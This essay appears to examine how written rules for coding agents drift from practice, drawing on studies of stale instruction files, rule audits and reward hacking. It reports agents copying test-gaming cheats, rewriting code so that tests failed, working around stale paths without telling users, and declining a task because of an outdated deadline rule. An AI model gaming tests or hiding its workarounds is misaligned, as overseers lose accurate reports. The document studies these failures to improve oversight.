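Departures from a rule can also make work safer. *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?* (Hollnagel, 2017) contrasts "work-as-imagined", people's assumptions about how work should be done, with "work-as-done", what actually happens. The distinction goes back to French ergonomics in the 1950s. Hollnagel thinks the gap is hardest to close when people write procedures for others, because the writers get little feedback and work at a different time and place from those doing the work. He advises organisations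 to treat the gap as information about the work, without assuming that either side is right.

*Compliance and initiative*, a study of workers who produce radioactive medicines, describes operators who added their own steps because they did not fully trust their automated equipment. For example, they marked the vial that carries the product to the next machine. The study warns that audits can miss this kind of gap between written rules and practice. An audit that only looks for missing steps will not find the extra ones.

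At the shop, releasing to 1% of customers first is an improvement of this kind. If a new version miscalculates prices, it affects one order in a hundred until someone notices. An agent that has only the written norm follows it by getting passing tests and the release manager's approval, then releases to everyone at once, a risk that no engineer on the team would take.

Investigators can easily mistake such improvements for the cause of an accident. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker, quoted in *Rasmussen and practical drift*, argues that departures from procedure may precede safe outcomes as often as they precede accidents. After a failed release, investigators will find that the team departed from the handbook, but the team may also have done so before the 500 releases that went well.

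A team trying to tell an improvement from an eroded rule can ask whether the departure reduces the harm the rule is meant to prevent. For example, a staged release reduces that harm, while a loosely declared emergency doesn't. But NASA's engineers also believed their decisions were safe, and they had analyses to support this. So it helps to have someone outside the team answer the question, or for the team to agree in advance on what measured result would change its mind.

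### Rules about things that no longer exist

Software changes quickly, so the most common drift in instruction files is probably that they fall out of date with the code. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study in which Treude and Baltes checked the instruction files of 356 repositories and found outdated references to code in 23% of them.

The agent can also change. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) examined the built-in instructions of coding agents and found that Claude Code's policy on writing comments had changed five times. A team that wrote "do not add obvious comments" to correct an old version might later find the rule unnecessary, or find that it now suppresses comments the team wants.

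Teams rarely delete old instructions to keep their files current. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, tracked 247,694 instructions through the history of 1,867 repositories. The number of instructions in a file grew by 226% on average over its lifetime, so a file that began with 12 would end up with about 39. About two thirds of the instructions that disappeared were lost in rewrites that removed at least three quarters of a file at once. After these rewrites, the files grew again, faster than before.

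Chakrabarti found that older instructions were less likely to be removed than newer ones. The repository data are correlational, but they are evidence against the idea that teams routinely remove instructions as they go out of date, since older instructions would then be more likely to disappear. The suggested explanation is that people forget why an instruction is there, and nobody wants to delete a line that might be preventing a problem. Only 0.9% of the instructions recorded the reasoning behind them. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites another study in which 26% of directives gave a reason, so the figure depends on what counts as a reason.

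### Do agents expose drift?

In a work-to-rule, employees protest by doing exactly what the rules require, including time-consuming steps they normally skip. Work slows down, sometimes badly, because the organisation depended on them ignoring some of its rules.

Agents that follow written rules literally might expose outdated ones by accident, much as workers do deliberately when they work to rule in protest. If a team's release checklist still requires a reply from a mailing list that nobody reads, engineers skip that line, but an agent waits for the reply. The wait would show that the checklist is out of date. The comparison is imperfect because the protesting workers know which rules are obsolete, whereas an agent may not.

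*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) provides the best evidence that agents follow written rules literally, even when the code does something else. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file prescribed one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might require progress messages to use Python's `print` command while the code used a logging library. Claude Code and Codex each added a feature to every project, twice. Of the 720 choices between conventions, 90.1% followed the outdated file and 4.2% followed the code.

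Whether this exposed the drift depended on the agent. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway. Codex mentioned it in two. In 20 runs, Codex rewrote existing code to match the outdated file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

Xu and Wu attribute this to the way agents receive information. The harness presents the instruction file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority, so that text planted in a web page or document cannot take control of them. To test this explanation, the researchers added one sentence to the user's own instructions, telling the agent to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that followed the code rose to 91.4%, and both agents reported conflicts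 in all 160 runs.

That sentence works well when the file is out of date, as it was in every one of these projects, but it could do harm when the code is wrong. Suppose the shop's file requires prices in whole cents, but engineers in a hurry have written three modules that use decimal fractions, which can cause rounding errors. An agent given the sentence would use decimal fractions too. The request to report inconsistencies is useful in both cases. A team could keep that request and let a person decide whether to follow the file or the code, though Xu and Wu did not test the request separately.

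The main objection to the work-to-rule comparison is that agents adapt too, often without telling anyone. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) tested three outdated instructions from real projects. Across 732 runs, two Claude models worked on 22 bugs with each instruction left outdated, corrected or removed. When the instructions were outdated, the agents used an old test command in 78 of 80 runs and an old folder from a step-by-step procedure in 55 of 80. They never used an outdated code location, because the bugs did not require it.

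In 130 of the 133 runs that used an outdated path, the agent found the current one, typically within two tool calls. It told the user about the mismatch in only 21. No agent corrected the file or suggested correcting it, so the next session would meet the same obstacle. (Their task was to fix a bug, so they were not disobeying anyone.)

Together, the two studies suggest that agents follow outdated rules literally when they can and work around them when they can't. An agent can still follow an old convention to use `print`, because `print` still works, but it has to improvise when told to run tests in a folder that doesn't exist. In either case, the team may not learn that the rule is outdated. Agents don't follow every rule literally, however, since they don't stop when a project bans AI contributions.

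The old test command is a particular risk for the release norm. The folder it pointed to had moved, so the test program found no tests and ended with an error. But the agents passed its output through a second program that displays only the last few lines, and the shell reported success because that second program succeeded. In 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs with the old command, the first check of the repaired code ran no tests.

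If the shop's gate checks the shell's result, it will let an untested release through. A rule like the one in ActPlane, which checks the test program's own exit code, would block that release. A team can also require a minimum number of completed tests, since a suite that normally runs 800 tests should not pass with none.

### How a shortcut spreads among agents

Among people, a deviation from the rules becomes normal as colleagues see it succeed. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether this also happens among agents, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tailoring the code to the tests and told the agent to say so if it could not complete the task as specified. In most experiments, agents could also open a record of their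 teammates' earlier work, which usually labelled code that passed the tests as "accepted".

These rates come from several of the experiments, all with the same OpenAI model:

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
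| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

Agents copied the identical cheat far more often when it was labeled accepted in the record. Labeling it rejected did not stop the copying, possibly because even a rejected cheat shows how to pass the test.

Here, accepting a deviation made it a precedent, much as a safe return did at NASA, but in one round instead of years. Objections also worked better before acceptance. When an honest agent warned its team about a cheat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the record had already accepted it.

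Cheating could also spread without labels. Vaid placed one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. In networks where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. In networks with warnings, it ended at 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

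The habit of cheating seems to depend mostly on what agents can read. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% compared with 32%). A team may therefore be able to reverse the effect by removing the bad example from the shared record, although Vaid has not tested this.

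These experiments show that copying can be very common, but they don't measure how common it is in practice, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Copying also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the set-up.

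An agent that searches old releases for guidance might find one in which a colleague skipped a failing test and the gate let it through. If the team only tightens the gate, the next agent can still find that example in the repository. The team should also repair the old change or clearly mark it as a mistake.

### Six weeks of failures in one repository

In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) followed what happens to rules after a team of agents starts working under them. Three AI tools working under shared rules made daily edits to the researcher's own repository of notes and scripts for job applications, language study and paperwork. Whenever an agent made a mistake that could happen again, the researcher recorded it and either corrected the affected file or added a written rule or an automated check.

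The study covers six weeks from 4 September 2026 and lists 118 failures, three of them from outside that period. Stale documentation was the largest category, with 48 failures, followed by wrong facts stated by an agent, with 20. But 35 of the 48 came to light on a single day, when Aliabadi ran two audits of the whole repository. Without those 35, stale documentation accounts for 13 of 83 failures, so its lead depends partly on how hard someone looked for it.

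Drift also kept recurring in new forms, because each check stopped only the pattern it was written for. After a check was added for files that must change together, drift appeared as outdated counts of scripts and workflow files. After a check was added for those counts, it appeared as references to renamed scripts.

#### What a model's audit found

A model audited the repository each month for stale statements. To measure how well this worked, Aliabadi took a copy of the repository from just before a large clean-up. It contained 47 statements known to be stale, and Aliabadi planted 20 more errors. Three Claude models each audited the copy three times.

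| Model | Known stale statements found, on average | Planted errors found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 26% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41% | 83% |

At least 93% of the findings in every audit were correct, so a person who reads the report wastes little time on false findings. But a clean report is weak evidence that there is no drift, because even the best model missed half of the known cases. Repeating the audit helped somewhat. Sonnet's three audits together found 64% of the known cases, but all nine audits missed the same 12 statements.

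The audits were best at finding stale statements that contradicted another current file. Across the nine audits, they found 30 of 37 such statements, but only two of the five that couldn't be recognised without the repository's history. Planted errors were easier to find than real ones, so a company that tests its audit with invented errors will probably overestimate how well it finds real ones. The result for real errors may also be too high, since an earlier audit by a model had already found 22 of the 47 real errors.

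#### Replaying old failures

Aliabadi then tested whether five earlier fixes were still needed. For each, an agent repeated the original task in two copies of the repository, one from just before the fix and one with only the fix added. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did each task three times in each copy:

| Original failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left outdated counts in the documentation | Check before commit | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
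| Quoted a decision that a later entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Used a forbidden dash in a cover letter | Check before commit | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wiped unsaved notes with a git command | Hook | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Greatly overestimated how long a task would take | Written rule | Task declined | Task declined |

The agent declined the last task because another rule required it to postpone non-essential work near a deadline. The copies contained old deadlines, but the computer's clock showed the real date, so the deadlines looked imminent. The agent declined in one other run for the same reason, so the first row has only two results with the fix.

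Aliabadi concludes that rules can outlast the failures that led to them, because newer models may no longer make those mistakes. Three of the four completed tasks fit this conclusion, but only the reversed-decision task removed a written rule and still tested the behaviour. In the cover-letter task, a written ban on the dash remained in both copies. In the git task, the agent saved the notes properly and never tried the dangerous command, so the hook had nothing to block.

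Three runs are also very few. If an agent makes a mistake in one session out of five, it will get through three runs without making it about half the time:

```
0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51
```

Even the clearest result, three failures out of three against none out of two, is not statistically significant. The original mistakes also involved different models or tools from the main replay, so a newer model is not the only possible explanation. One person designed the repository, wrote most of the fixes and judged the results, so the percentages may not apply to a company with many developers. The method is more useful than the numbers, since all 30 sessions took ten minutes and cost about $3.55.

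### Keeping rules and practice together

The simplest remedy is to give people and agents the same text. Nova, the part of the open-source cloud platform OpenStack that runs virtual machines, has this policy. According to OpenStack's *Agentic Coding*, project rules belong in documentation for human readers or in automated checks, and contributors should avoid adding rules for agents alone. The AGENTS.md file mainly points to that documentation, with a few warnings about common mistakes. When it approaches 100 lines, contributors must prune it before adding more.

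OpenStack gives no data on how well this works, but one of Mehtiyev and colleagues' cases supports it. In the project with the outdated procedure, a second instruction file already gave the right folder, but agents still went to the old folder in about two thirds of runs. With a single text, nobody can forget to update a second copy, and people who use the text every day are likely to notice when it is wrong.

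Correcting an outdated instruction works better than deleting it. In one experiment, agents still guessed the old location in 20 of 80 runs after the old folder name was deleted from the procedure. None did after the name was corrected.

**Counting overrides and waivers** can reveal the first kind of drift, even though each exception may look reasonable on its own. If the shop declares two emergencies in January and 40 in June, either the system has become much less reliable or people are using the word "emergency" differently. Counting alone is not always enough. In the NASA case, everyone knew about the recurring damage but had come to see it as acceptable. A count is more useful with a threshold set in advance, such as five emergency releases a month, above which somebody outside the team reviews them. Counting also misses anyone who bypasses the gate without asking for an exception.

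Expiry dates suit rules with a temporary reason, such as an instruction to ignore one unreliable test. For a rule that protects something important, the date should prompt a review, and the rule should stay in force until someone decides whether to keep it. Otherwise a ban on deleting customer data could lapse because someone missed a reminder. Aliabadi suggests recording which model made a rule necessary and when to test it again. None of these studies measured whether such dates reduce drift.

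Slightly more evidence supports giving each rule an owner. Chakrabarti found that people deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, perhaps because they remembered why they wrote them. But people change jobs, so a rule should belong to a role, such as the release manager, and the reason for it should be written next to it.

Chakrabarti also tested the value of recording reasons. A model repeatedly revised a set of instructions for writing tasks whose exact requirements it could not see. The final set was 211% larger than the reference set when the model kept no notes on why each instruction was there, and 1.4% larger when it did. Both versions met 44% of the hidden requirements, so the notes kept the set short without improving the results. The tasks were artificial, but writing down a reason takes a minute, and a later reader may be unable to reconstruct it.

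**Removing a rule in a test copy** shows directly whether it still does anything. A team can do it like this:

1. Choose a task that once led to the failure, and make two copies of the repository, one with the rule and one without.
2. Remove the rule everywhere, including any repetition of it in other files.
3. Set the clock to a date that fits the copy, and cut off access to live systems.
4. Run the task many times in each copy, with every model the team uses.
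5. If the failure returns only without the rule, keep the rule. If it appears in neither copy, consider retiring the rule, depending on how much harm one failure would do.

Testing rules by removing them one at a time can mislead when two of them serve the same purpose. Suppose one instruction tells agents to run the tests before every commit, and another tells them never to commit untested code. An agent will probably behave well if either is missing, so both look unnecessary, but it may go back to committing untested code if both are deleted. Chakrabarti points out that testing every combination is impossible in practice. A file with 39 instructions has about 550 billion combinations. A team can at least group the rules that serve the same purpose and test each group as a whole.

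### Safety rules that never fire

A rule that has blocked nothing for a year looks like a good candidate for deletion. But an empty log fits several situations:

- Current models no longer attempt the forbidden action.
- Agents have read about the rule and avoid the action because of it.
- The situation in which an agent would attempt it has not come up.
- The check is broken and lets the action through.

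Aliabadi's hook was meant to block the git command that had wiped the notes, but it missed the command when an agent put an extra option before "reset". That miss would not have appeared in the log. The same hook blocked 13 of 19 commands that delete whole folders and all four attempts to overwrite shared history, so agents in that repository still tried dangerous commands.

Rare events can leave a useful rule idle for years. Suppose an agent would delete the customer database in one session out of 100,000, and the shop runs 20,000 sessions a year. The chance that the rule has nothing to block in a given year is:

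```
(1 − 1/100,000)^20,000 ≈ 0.82
```

The rule prevents one deletion every five years on average, so in about four years out of five it appears useless. Replaying a task 30 times would almost certainly show no benefit either.

A safe result in a replay also holds only for the conditions tested. In Vaid's experiments, one OpenAI model cheated in 9% of cases when it hadn't seen an accepted cheat and in 86% when it had. A team that tested this model by itself might conclude that it hardly needs a rule against cheating, then deploy it alongside other agents, where it may see accepted cheats.

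For a rule against serious and permanent harm, it makes more sense to compare the time spent maintaining it with the loss it might prevent. If the database rule takes two hours a year to maintain, and replacing a lost database would take 2,000 hours of work, a one-in-five chance each year of preventing that loss is worth about 400 hours a year. As with the release gate, the team can also test the check itself. For the database rule, it can send several forms of the forbidden command to a copy of the database that contains no real data.
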